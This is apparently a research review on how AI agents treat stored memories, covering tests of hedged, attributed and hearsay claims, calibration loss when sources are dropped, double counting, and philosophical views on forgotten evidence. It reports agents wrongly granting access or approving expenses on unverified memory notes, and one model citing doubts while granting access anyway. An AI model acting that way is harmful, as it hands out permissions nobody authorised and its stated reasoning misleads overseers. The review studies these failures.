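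These results come from models at temperature 0, which makes their output as predictable as possible. Kwon repeated the test with three models at 0.7, where answers vary more, and again found much higher rates for confident wordings than for hedged ones. But GPT-4o mini's rate for the claim attributed to a user fell from 0.67 to 0.40, and Claude Sonnet's rate for "probably" rose from zero to 0.27. Attributing a claim to a user may therefore lower the rate somewhat more, and hedging it somewhat less, than the main table suggests.

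### Budgets and earlier answers

In a second task, an agent approves, denies or escalates expenses, and its memory overstates how much money remains. All five models wrongly approved 38% of the expenses, whether the figure was unattributed, came from "a user" or came from the "system of record". This rate, too, comes from the mix of requests, and in this task the attribution made no difference even for Claude Haiku.

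Hedges were less reliable in the budget task than in the access task. "Probably" had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen, and it lowered Claude Sonnet's error rate only to 0.33, a difference of about two decisions in 40. "A user thinks" had prevented every wrongful grant in the access task, but GPT-4o mini and Llama still made the maximum number of budget errors when the claim was worded that way. Only a statement that nobody had ever reconciled the figure kept the error rate at 0.05 or below in all five models.

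This may be because an approximate budget is still useful. An agent can reasonably approve a $50 expense if the account probably contains around $5,000, but if Alice is "probably an admin", she may not have the required clearance at all. Kwon didn't test this explanation.

In a simpler test, the memory began "You concluded the answer is" and gave a wrong number without the working behind it. Claude Sonnet and Llama repeated the number in all 16 cases, Qwen in 12, and Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini in eight. The test had no version that credited the number to someone else, so it can't show whether presenting it as the model's own conclusion made the models more likely to repeat it.

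### "Reportedly" and other signs of hearsay

Some hedges express the speaker's own doubt, while others show that the speaker heard the claim elsewhere. Kwon compared three groups of phrases in the access task. Depending on the model, the average rate of wrongful grants was 0 to 0.13 for "probably", "may be" and "might be", 0 to 0.27 for statements that nobody had checked the claim, and 0.27 to 0.54 for hearsay.

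Results for hearsay, which Kwon calls a "near-universal blind spot", differed widely among the three phrases tested: "rumor has it", "someone said" and "reportedly". With "reportedly", four of the five models made wrongful grants at a rate of 0.81, the same as for the bare claim, and Llama's rate was 0.68. Claude Haiku made no wrongful grants with the other two phrases, so "reportedly" accounts for its entire hearsay average of 0.27.

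A further test compared more phrases in three models, with 20 decisions for each phrase. The table gives a selection.

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Sources say" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| "Apparently" | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Someone said" | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "I heard" | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
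| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The effect of a phrase depends on the model. "I heard" prevented every wrongful grant by Claude Sonnet and none by Llama. A memory that shortened the manager's remark to "The contract reportedly renews in March" would still show that the date was secondhand, but many of these models might treat the date as established.

A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did better, averaging only 0.05 across the three hearsay phrases, though the smaller GPT-5.4 mini averaged 0.41. So the failure isn't inevitable, and Kwon's five main models may not represent the ones companies use now.

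Kwon read 19 explanations from each of three models that had wrongly granted access, to see whether the models overlooked "reportedly" or noticed it and acted anyway. None of the explanations from GPT-4o mini or Llama gave the word as a reason for doubt. Of Claude Sonnet's 19 explanations, 18 included a doubt, even though the model granted access each time.

This result calls for caution because a keyword search identified the doubts, and a model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. In the example Kwon quotes, Sonnet also objects that the clearance comes from memory rather than an authoritative source. That objection would also apply to a memory without "reportedly", so Sonnet may have been commenting on the memory in general. Either way, mentioning the problem didn't lead it to escalate.

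Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found something similar with suspicious statistics. The models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then gave their own. In some versions, one source supported its figure with an impossibly narrow margin of error. The models usually spotted this flaw when asked to review the claim by itself, but they rarely used that ability in the discussion.

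The researchers measured the source's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources),

which is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the source. In one example, an analyst estimated customer retention at 49% while the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's narrow margin suspicious but settled on 52–55%, which gives the analyst an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Across the retention scenarios, three Claude models questioned the impossible figure in 15% to 29% of cases. Even when they did, they still endorsed its source 48% to 77% of the time.

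### False restrictions and outdated truths

The access agents also refused legitimate requests when the memory understated a user's role, which a general tendency to grant requests can't explain. Kwon tested this by reversing the error, so that Alice was really an admin but the memory described her as a viewer. When the false claim was unhedged, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama denied every legitimate request. When it was hedged with "probably" or "rumor has it", Claude Sonnet and Llama escalated the requests instead, while GPT-4o mini still denied them all.

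The same thing can happen when nobody has said anything false. In Kwon's test of outdated memories, mem0 and LangMem still listed Alice as an admin because they never received the update that she had lost the role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided 16 requests using each product's memories, and wrongly granted 11 with mem0's and 12 with LangMem's. It wrongly granted none when the original conversation included the correction.

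Recording who made the claim would probably not have prevented these errors. "A user said Alice was an admin" would still have been an accurate record of the conversation, and most of the models acted on similar wording in the first test. The agent needed to know how old the claim was or where to look up Alice's current role.

Kwon also points out that a wrongful grant can be the fault of a company's policy rather than the model, because the company may choose to let its agent act on stored clearances, including outdated ones. The experiments count every wrongful grant as an error so that they can measure reliance on memory. They can't show how often working agents act on bad memories, because the people, conversations and requests were all invented.

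### Do language models take sources into account?

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a claim is worded rather than to its source. Other research supports only part of this, and whether a model responds to the source depends heavily on what the source is and on the model's task.

The idea that language models respond to sources much as people do goes back at least to *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT and two smaller models false statements, such as that water is highly toxic, written as tweets, blogs, news reports or research papers. The models answered more questions wrongly as the style became more authoritative. In another experiment, opinions had less influence on ChatGPT and one of the smaller models when attributed to "your enemy". Kwon's tests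 had no comparable speaker whom the model had reason to distrust.

More recent evidence on hearsay comes from Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, who measured probabilities instead of decisions. Suppose wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. The models estimated such probabilities before and after reading a new sentence, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Each situation had one sentence that should raise the probability and one that should lower it. The average movement in the right direction was therefore

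s = (p₊ − p₋) / 2,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities after the supporting and opposing sentences.

The models generally moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The wording "Someone said that" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 model setups, which included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang also found that the wording made movement in the wrong direction more common in seven setups, so it didn't simply make models more cautious.

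A small change in probability may not change a decision, which may explain part of the disagreement with Kwon. In an invented example, an agent grants access if it thinks Alice is at least 70% likely to be an admin. With a bare note, it estimates 90%. "Someone said" lowers the estimate to 82%, so the agent takes the source into account but still grants access. If "probably" lowers it to 60%, the agent escalates. This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since "someone said" did change many decisions in Kwon's own tests.

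*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of expressing a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France. Across 16 small and medium-sized models, claims with "might be" were significantly less persuasive than average, which agrees with Kwon. Claims attributed to someone's belief, such as "My brother believes", were too. Appeals to an authority were significantly more persuasive than average, while hearsay such as "I've heard that" didn't differ significantly from it.

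"My brother believes" names a speaker and also hints at doubt, as "a user thinks" does, so its weak effect doesn't prove that the brother's identity mattered. The result for authorities is clearer evidence that sources matter. An authority could increase acceptance here because the models already had the right answer and often rejected the false one. Kwon's models had no other information about Alice and accepted the bare claim completely, which left no room for an increase.

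Sources also matter more when claims conflict. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government agencies over social media users. When the models could also answer that the question couldn't be settled, most seldom did, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking of sources. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and social media users with more followers. But an agent with a single note about a renewal date has no competing claim to prompt it to compare sources.

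A model can prefer certain sources without judging them well. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. A source's influence barely correlated with its popularity (0.07) or its reliability (0.03). Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at using a source's reliability. The paper acknowledges that its prompts might come across as hearsay, since a user tells the model what a source said.

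*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) examines how people and language models word claims, rather than how they read them. Turkish verbs can take different past-tense endings depending partly on how the speaker knows about an event. In the study, people tended to choose the ending -DI for information from credible sources and -mIş for information from less credible ones. Language models didn't reliably do the same, and in the simplest version of the task, no individual model showed a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

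Agents can follow a rule about sources when the software explicitly separates confirmed claims from unconfirmed ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as customer-support agents. The policy let them change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Unconfirmed users insisted, claimed authority or cited sources. Five models never made the change for these users in 960 conversations each, and they accepted at least 98% of requests from verified users.

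One of those five was Llama 3.3 70B, which abandoned correct answers to test questions in at least 96% of conversations when a user disagreed. So whether it gave in depended on the task. The policy specified which source counted, and the agent had the system message in its context. Kwon's access agent had neither a rule about acceptable sources nor a current verification status. If memory software rewrote "the user says they are verified" as "the user is verified", an agent with the stricter policy might no longer be able to tell whether the claim came from the user or the system, but Basta and colleagues didn't test stored memories.

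### How close is this to the sleeper effect?

A sleeper effect is possible only if the discounting cue lowers belief at first, and the access test shows roughly which words do this to agents. For each phrase, the possible rise is

rate of wrongful grants for the bare claim − rate with the phrase included.

The table gives the smallest and largest values among Kwon's five models.

| Words lost from the memory | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
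|---|---|---|
| "A user states" | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "Probably" | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| "A user thinks" | 0.81 | 0.81 |

"Probably" acted as a discounting cue for every model, but "a user states" clearly did so only for Claude Haiku. Losing the hedge is therefore more like the sleeper effect than losing the speaker is. This is less true in the budget task, where removing "probably" would change nothing for GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

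Research on people has had similar results. Kumkale and Albarracín found little evidence that agreement later rises when the only reason for doubt is a distrusted source. The similarity may be a coincidence, because distrusted sources did lower people's agreement at first, whereas Kwon's unnamed user gave most models no reason for doubt.

Losing the record of who made a claim could still matter if the model had discounted that speaker. The results of Bian and colleagues suggest that some models might accept a claim from "your enemy" more readily if it became a bare statement. Removing the name of a respected source could instead weaken a claim when another contradicts it, since the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred named sources to the label "No source available". But that label may itself sound like a warning, and an ordinary memory would just leave the source out.

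The process also differs from the one in the human studies, where a person's agreement rises over days or weeks as the warning loses its influence. Kwon compared separate prompts, so no agent's confidence rose over time. An agent that reads "Alice's clearance is admin" in a new session has no earlier doubt to overcome. The effect in people is stronger when they think carefully about the message or when the warning comes after it, but an agent needs neither condition.

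## How much calibration is lost when sources are dropped?

If an agent is 80% confident in each of 100 stored facts and 80 of them are true, it is well calibrated. An agent that has lost its sources may still have an average confidence that matches its overall accuracy, but it can't distinguish the reliable facts from the unreliable ones. The Brier score can measure that loss.

### The Brier score

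*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the score to Brier, in 1950, and a method of splitting it into parts to Murphy, in 1973. For one claim, the score is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the agent gives the claim, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score for a set of claims is the average. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

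Suppose a share q of some facts is true and the agent gives each of them the probability p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) remains even then, because the agent doesn't know which facts are false.

Now suppose the facts come from several sources. Source i supplies a share wᵢ of them, a share qᵢ of its facts is true, and q̄ is the share of all the facts that is true. An agent that knows the sources can set p to qᵢ for each fact. An agent that has lost them can do no better than q̄ for every fact. The expected scores are

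- Σ wᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ) with sources kept, and
- q̄(1 − q̄) with all the facts pooled.

Since Σ wᵢqᵢ equals q̄, subtracting the first score from the second leaves

Σ wᵢqᵢ² − q̄² = Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − q̄)².

Pooling the sources increases the Brier score by exactly the variance of reliability across them. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) calls this kind of loss "grouping loss".

The result assumes that nothing else in a note indicates how reliable it is. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the loss is the average variance among the facts that a predictor can't tell apart. If every temperature in an agent's memory came from the same sensor, the agent could work out the source from the subject and would lose nothing on those facts.

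### A hundred stored facts

The following numbers are invented. An agent's memory holds 100 facts, of which 86.5% are true.

| Source | Facts | Share true | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database readings | 50 | 98% | 1 |
| The user | 30 | 85% | 4.5 |
| Search snippets | 20 | 60% | 8 |

The next table compares three ways of using this memory. In the last two columns, the agent acts on a fact only if its confidence is above 0.9.

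| Treatment of sources | Confidence | Brier score | Facts acted on | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.98, 0.85 or 0.60 | 0.096 | 50 | 1 |
| Dropped, one pooled confidence | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped, every fact treated as certain | 1 | 0.135 | 100 | 13.5 |

With sources kept, the score is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.096. Pooling the facts adds the variance in reliability between sources, 0.021. The search snippets account for about two thirds of that variance, although they are only a fifth of the facts, because their reliability is far from the average. Treating every fact as certain adds a further (1 − 0.865)², or 0.018. Most of Kwon's agents came close to treating a plain claim as certain.

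The pooled agent is perfectly calibrated overall, since it is 86.5% confident in each fact and 86.5% of its facts are true. But it is too confident about the snippets and not confident enough about the database readings. Because it is equally confident in every fact, it would act on none of them at a threshold of 0.9 and on all 100 at 0.8, with 13.5 expected errors. An agent that had kept its sources would act on 80 facts at 0.8, with 5.5 expected errors.

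Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an extreme example of the same problem. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of being true and half have a 10% chance, and a predictor answers 50% every time. It is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the cases apart, which adds 0.16 to its Brier score. Adjusting its confidence afterwards can't recover this loss, because every case has the same score and so gets the same adjustment.

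In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in stored memories in a simulation where they had made some memories out of date. The recorded confidence had a Brier score of 0.319. A model that estimated reliability from features including a memory's source, age and consistency with other memories improved the score to 0.209.

Much of this improvement may have come from assigning memories less than 100% confidence. The average gap between recorded confidence and accuracy was also 0.319, and the two figures would match if the system had treated every memory as certain and 31.9% had been wrong. In that case, giving every memory the same confidence of 0.681 would have scored 0.217, only slightly worse than the fitted model.

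### One report counted twice

An agent that loses its sources may also count one report as two. Suppose it gives a claim even odds, then reads a report confirming the claim from a source that is right 80% of the time. The report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives a probability of 0.80. If the agent's memory holds two copies of the report and the agent treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, which raises them to 16 to 1 and the probability to 0.94.

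The agent has learned nothing new, but its confidence now exceeds the threshold of 0.9. With 100 such claims, it would act on all of them and expect about 6 errors, but make about 20. The duplicate also adds (0.94 − 0.80)², or 0.02, to the Brier score, about as much as pooling did in the previous example.

Double counting is much older than language models. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) defines it as combining two opinions when the evidence behind one depends on the evidence behind the other. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) calls it "data incest" in social networks, where the same opinion can reach someone through several friends.

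Ordinary memory software can create the duplicates. Under mem0's add-only method, every extracted fact becomes "an independent record", according to Mem0's *The Token Efficient Memory Algorithm*. Mem0's documentation also lists a step that removes duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each text. This normally finds only identical texts, so "Contract renews in March" and "The supplier contract renews in March" could both remain, even if they came from the manager's one remark.

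Other systems count repetitions deliberately. *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that merges identical claims, counts the evidence for them, and can promote a claim with repeated support to "stable". If such a system counts the manager's December reminder as new support for the November remark, it could promote the renewal date to "stable" without anyone checking the contract.

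Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested this kind of promotion on synthetic records of agents' work. When the software saved claims because they occurred often, 60% of the claims it saved should not have been saved. A method that grouped observations with a shared origin and looked for counterevidence reduced this to 4%. On 120 real examples from the researchers' own projects, the rates were 44% and 3%, but the second method sent 69% of the examples to a person for review.

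Language models often treat copies as added evidence even when they can see all of them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models to judge false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one news report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For the small Llama 3.2 model, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they weren't simply multiplying the odds for each report.

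Telling the models that the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama, but with that note Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. A model can therefore be told that reports share a source and still not take it into account. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with medical research. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 always recognised when two publications reported the same trial, but it still gave the second one too much weight when it combined the evidence.

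Counting each source once isn't always right either, because reports from one source can be partly independent. A person who checks a calendar on three different days provides more evidence than one note copied three times. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much more in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their example, a source gives three agreeing reports, each 65% reliable. The last column below shows their figures converted into a probability, starting from even odds.

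| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues then told models to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which moved their answers further from the correct probability when the reports were independent. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. To weigh repeated claims correctly, an agent needs to know where they came from and how closely they depend on each other.

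### Updating with and without reliability

In the example of 100 facts, losing the sources changed the agent's confidence but not what it believed. When stored claims conflict, losing the sources can also change what it believes. Suppose a contract renews in either March or May, and both are equally likely before any evidence. A database reading gives March, and two independent search snippets give May. A claim with reliability r multiplies the odds of the month it names by r/(1 − r).

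With the reliabilities from the earlier example, the database reading multiplies the odds of March by 49, and each snippet divides them by 1.5. The odds are then about 22 to 1, and the agent is 96% confident in March. If the agent has lost the sources and gives each claim the pooled reliability of 0.865, the two snippets outweigh the database reading, and the agent is 86.5% confident in May.

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer. Nous updates these probabilities when it reads a new statement. Singh compared it with a version that treated the newest statement as true.

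The probabilistic update made no useful difference on 385 questions from LoCoMo, a common test of memory over long conversations. A language model judged 69.6% of the answers correct with the full system and 72.5% with the simpler rule. On a stricter measure based on matching words, the scores were 36.8 and 36.3.

Singh attributes this to the software giving every statement the same reliability, so the update could only favour values that were repeated or recent. A simulation without a language model supported this explanation. With constant reliability, the update found the current value 67.1% of the time, while believing the newest statement was right 73.5% of the time. When each observation carried its source's true reliability, the update was right every time, and believing the newest statement was right 74.3% of the time.

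In real conversations, true reliabilities aren't known, so Singh had a language model estimate them from wording such as "maybe" or "confirmed". The next test used 60 invented histories in which people made conflicting statements about changing facts. In four of the five types of history, confident statements tended to be true.

| Method | Those four types | True claims hedged, false ones confident |
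|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic update with estimated reliability | 100% | 0% |
| Language model reading every statement | 90% | 17% |
| Believe the newest statement | 67% | 42% |
| Believe the most frequent statement | 46% | 50% |

The update therefore helps only if the reliability signal is right. This signal came from hedges rather than from the source, so the result is better evidence for keeping "I think" than for keeping "the user said". Estimates based on the source can be wrong too. Singh limited how much a statement was trusted according to the channel it came through, and accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a low-trust channel.

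*Belief Memory* (2026) did find a benefit on LoCoMo, where replacing its probabilistic memory with one that stored definite conclusions clearly lowered scores. Singh's comparison was different because the simpler version still listed every value the system had seen for an attribute. Singh also used only three conversations, so Singh's result doesn't show that probabilities never help on this test.

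### What memory benchmarks measure

LoCoMo gives an agent few chances to benefit from knowing its sources. Singh points out that most of its questions concern facts that someone states once or that don't change back and forth. According to *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), 1,122 of 1,535 LoCoMo questions (73%) depend on a single message, so an agent answering them rarely has to weigh two sources.

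The scoring also hides the loss. If a benchmark tested each of the 100 facts in the earlier example and required an answer, all three agents would give the same answers and score 86.5%, even though the agent that kept its sources would make far fewer errors when deciding what to act on. A memory product can therefore drop every source and still do well on such a test.

Ranjan and colleagues note that calibration tests check whether a model's confidence matches the accuracy of its answers, which doesn't reveal whether the model knows where an answer came from. Some newer benchmarks come closer to testing this. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) gives agents conflicting memories of a user and grades whether their confidence fits the evidence. An agent that states a disputed fact with full certainty gets the lowest mark.

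### When dropping sources costs little

If the sources are about equally reliable, the variance is small and so is the loss. For two sources that supply shares w and 1 − w of the facts, the variance is

w(1 − w)(q₁ − q₂)².

Suppose an agent gets half of its facts from each of two sources, forgets which source each fact came from, and gives every fact the same confidence, equal to the sources' average accuracy. If one source is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, this worsens the Brier score by only 0.0025. If the sources are a database that is right 98% of the time and search snippets that are right 60% of the time, it worsens the score by 0.036, over 14 times as much.

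The loss also matters little when an error does little harm. Suppose the agent can check a fact before acting on it, and a check always reveals the truth. It should act without checking if the expected harm from an error is less than the burden of a check. The threshold of 0.9 used earlier is right when an error is ten times as bad as a check. The table gives the total expected burden of errors and checks for the 100 facts, measured in checks.

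| Cost of one error | Sources kept | One pooled confidence | Every fact treated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 checks | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 checks | 47.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 10 checks | 60 | 100 | 135 |
| 100 checks | 100 | 100 | 1,350 |

Sources affect which facts are worth checking when an error is between 2.5 and 50 times as bad as having to make a check. When an error is only twice as bad, even the search snippets aren't worth checking, so the sources make no difference. When it is 100 times as bad, even the database readings are worth checking, and an agent with one pooled confidence does as well as one that kept its sources. An agent that treats every fact as certain never checks and does very badly.

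How much harm an error does depends on the action rather than the memory. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* gives the example of an address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it without checking to send routine documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. When software drops sources as it saves a note, it usually has no information about which of these tasks the agent will later have to do.

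A small average loss can also hide a serious error. If 99 facts came from the database and one came from a forum post, pooling would add only 0.0014 to the Brier score. But if the post supplied the notice period for the supplier contract, the agent would decide when to send the cancellation letter as if that period were nearly 98% certain, when it has only a 60% chance of being right.

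## Is it reasonable to keep a belief and forget the reasons for it?

In January, the office manager's agent has a note that the supplier contract renews in March, but no record of what the note was based on. Most people can't recall their reasons for most of what they know either. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a fault. If it isn't, it may be sensible for software to keep conclusions and drop their sources.

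*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) contrasts two theories of how people should manage their beliefs. Under a foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only while they have a satisfactory reason for it. Under a coherence theory, they may hold it as long as it fits with their other beliefs, regardless of how they formed it.

### The case for forgetting

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman thought a foundations theory was too demanding because it requires people to keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief they can no longer justify. He argued that people generally can't remember their justifications, so they would have to abandon most of what they believe, and that trying to remember them would clutter their minds with information they don't need.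 Harman concluded that people should give up a belief only when they come to think their reasons for it were no good.

Peter Gärdenfors, another critic of the foundations theory, made a similar argument in 1990. According to Doyle, Gärdenfors argued that tracking the sources of beliefs takes a lot of effort, and that most beliefs stay justified without it because people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

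Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) gives memory a more positive role. Someone near the end of a long proof relies on the earlier lines without working through them again. Burge holds that memory adds no evidence for those lines but preserves them along with the person's entitlement, or right, to rely on them. A person can have an entitlement without being able to state the reasons behind it. Burge extends the idea to testimony, since he thinks people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. On this view, the manager could be entitled to believe the March date because Priya told her, and could remain entitled after forgetting the conversation.

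In a well-known example from Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Sally reads about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. A year later she still believes broccoli is good for her but has forgotten the article. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. Internalism, the view that a belief's justification depends on what the person can access in their own mind, has trouble explaining this, because Sally can no longer access her evidence. Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence.

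### When the forgotten reason was a bad one

Goldman then changes one detail, so that Sally's only source was an unreliable tabloid. Her state of mind a year later is the same as in the first version, but he thinks her belief is unjustified. It would be strange if a badly supported belief became justified just because the person who held it forgot where it came from.

Burge and Goldman can answer that memory preserves a belief's justification but doesn't add to it. A belief that was unjustified when Sally formed it stays unjustified until she finds better evidence. This answer is sensible for both versions of the story, but it doesn't help Sally, who can't tell which version she is in.

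Harman's theory is clearer about what Sally may do. As Doyle quotes him, people may go on fully accepting something unless they have a special reason not to, so Sally may keep her belief in both cases. A defender could add that her mistake was trusting the tabloid, and that she isn't making a second one by keeping the belief now. But a defender who says this accepts the result described as strange in the objection, that the tabloid stops counting against Sally's belief once she forgets it.

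Feldman suggests that people often acquire a new justification to replace the one they lost. He couldn't remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he had good reason to keep believing it, because he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He would consider it unjustified to believe that next Sunday would be sunny if he had no forecast and no similar record of being right about the weather.

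In debriefing experiments, psychologists give participants fake evidence for a belief, then tell them it was fake. Many participants keep the belief anyway. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that keeping the belief is irrational even on a coherence theory like Harman's, because the participants now have a positive reason to distrust their evidence. But people can apply Harman's rule only if they remember which beliefs rested on the discredited evidence.

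### Do these defences work for an agent's notes?

Harman's argument depends on how little people can remember. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, warns against this kind of reasoning, which concludes that one way of revising beliefs is rational because the alternative is too hard. Even if the argument works for people, an agent has different limits. Its context window has little space, so it has good reason to keep most sources out, but software can store them cheaply on disk until the agent needs them.

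Burge's defence applies only if memory preserves what the person originally had a right to believe. Rewritten notes can fail to do this. In Liu and Zhao's study, for example, a model turned a hope to establish a sports academy into work already under way. Having a right to believe that someone hopes to build an academy doesn't justify believing that she is building one. Likewise, the manager's "I think" could support only a tentative belief in the March date, but the note presents the date as settled.

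An agent could use Feldman's defence if someone measured how often its stored facts turn out to be true. But a single figure for the whole store would treat a database reading and a forum post as equally reliable, which hurts calibration when they aren't. A lack of corrections is also weaker evidence for an agent than it was for Feldman, because a user may correct the renewal date in a session that is never saved to the agent's memory, or notice the error without telling the agent.

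Goldman's defence depends on Sally having had good grounds for trusting the newspaper when she formed her belief. An extracted fact may have been stored without any such grounds. The model that wrote "Contract renews in March" had to decide whether the date was worth keeping, but its instructions may not have required it to judge whether the date was true.

These defences work best for a store that the software fills from one reliable source, such as a database the company keeps up to date. The agent then has good reason to trust every entry, even though the entries don't include their source. The defences work badly for a store that mixes database readings with remarks people made in passing.

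### Finding what depended on Priya

Suppose Priya realises in January that she mixed up two suppliers, and the manager tells the agent, "Ignore what Priya told me in November." By Harman's rule, the agent should stop relying on the renewal date, because Priya's claim was its only reason to believe it. But the note doesn't mention Priya, so a search for her name won't find it.

Adding "from Priya" to the note would solve only part of the problem. The agent may also have saved "Send the cancellation letter by 30 January", a date 30 days before the earliest possible renewal in March. That entry also depends on what Priya said, although she never mentioned a letter.

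Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Doyle described a program that records the reasons for its conclusions and uses them to revise those conclusions when something changes. His 1992 paper gives a simplified version. Each piece of information is a node, which is "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. A reason has the form

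(I, O, c),

which means that the system must accept c whenever every node in I is in and every node in O is out. A premise needs no support from other nodes, so its reason has nothing in I or O. The contract example would look like this:

| Node | Reason | After Priya's retraction |
|---|---|---|
| P: What Priya said in November is right | ({}, {}, P) | Out |
| F: The forum post is right | ({}, {}, F) | In |
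| R: The contract renews in March | ({P}, {}, R) | Out |
| N: The notice period is 30 days | ({F}, {}, N) | In |
| D: The letter must go out by 30 January | ({R, N}, {}, D) | Out |

The system handles the retraction by deleting the reason for P. The renewal date then has no support, so it goes out, and then the deadline does too. The notice period stays in because it never depended on Priya. If the agent had also seen an invoice confirming March, the renewal date would have a second reason and would stay in.

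A node that goes out isn't necessarily false. The contract may still renew in March, and the agent now has to find out.

Doyle's system also requires non-circular support for every accepted node. Suppose the agent later reads its own deadline and takes it as evidence that the contract renews in March. The date now seems to have a second reason, but the deadline itself depends on the date. When Priya retracts her claim, the system removes both the date and the deadline. A memory that only counted the entries in favour of March would keep them.

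Doyle uses the list O to answer Harman. A designer can give any belief α the extra reason

({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α),

which keeps it in until somebody challenges it. A system that records reasons can therefore be as reluctant to change its beliefs as Harman wanted. With this extra reason, the March date would survive Priya's retraction unless the software treated the retraction as a direct challenge to the date.

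Doyle also points out that Gärdenfors complained about how much computation it takes to keep track of reasons but never calculated it. If every reason has an empty O, the time needed for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs that the reasons mention, and is typically much less. Gärdenfors preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant a person should be to give each one up. Doyle replies that if such a ranking captured the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date would take roughly as much computation as keeping the reasons up to date.

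He accepts that people don't revise their beliefs in this way, but thinks they might still prefer a computer that does. Pollock and Gillies also defend a role for reasons in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. They argue that a theory of belief revision must include the arguments that support a person's beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them.

### Correcting a sum from memory

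Withdrawing a wrong answer leaves the agent with no answer. To find the right one, it needs something to work from. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, a June paper separate from the tests of false claims about Alice, measured how this depends on what the memory keeps. One of the problems runs as follows:

1. A customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The correct total is $28 + $18 = $46.
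2. A false statement that the pens come to $27 leads the model to a total of $55, and later messages keep using the wrong figure.
3. The software reduces the conversation to a short memory and starts a new session with nothing else.
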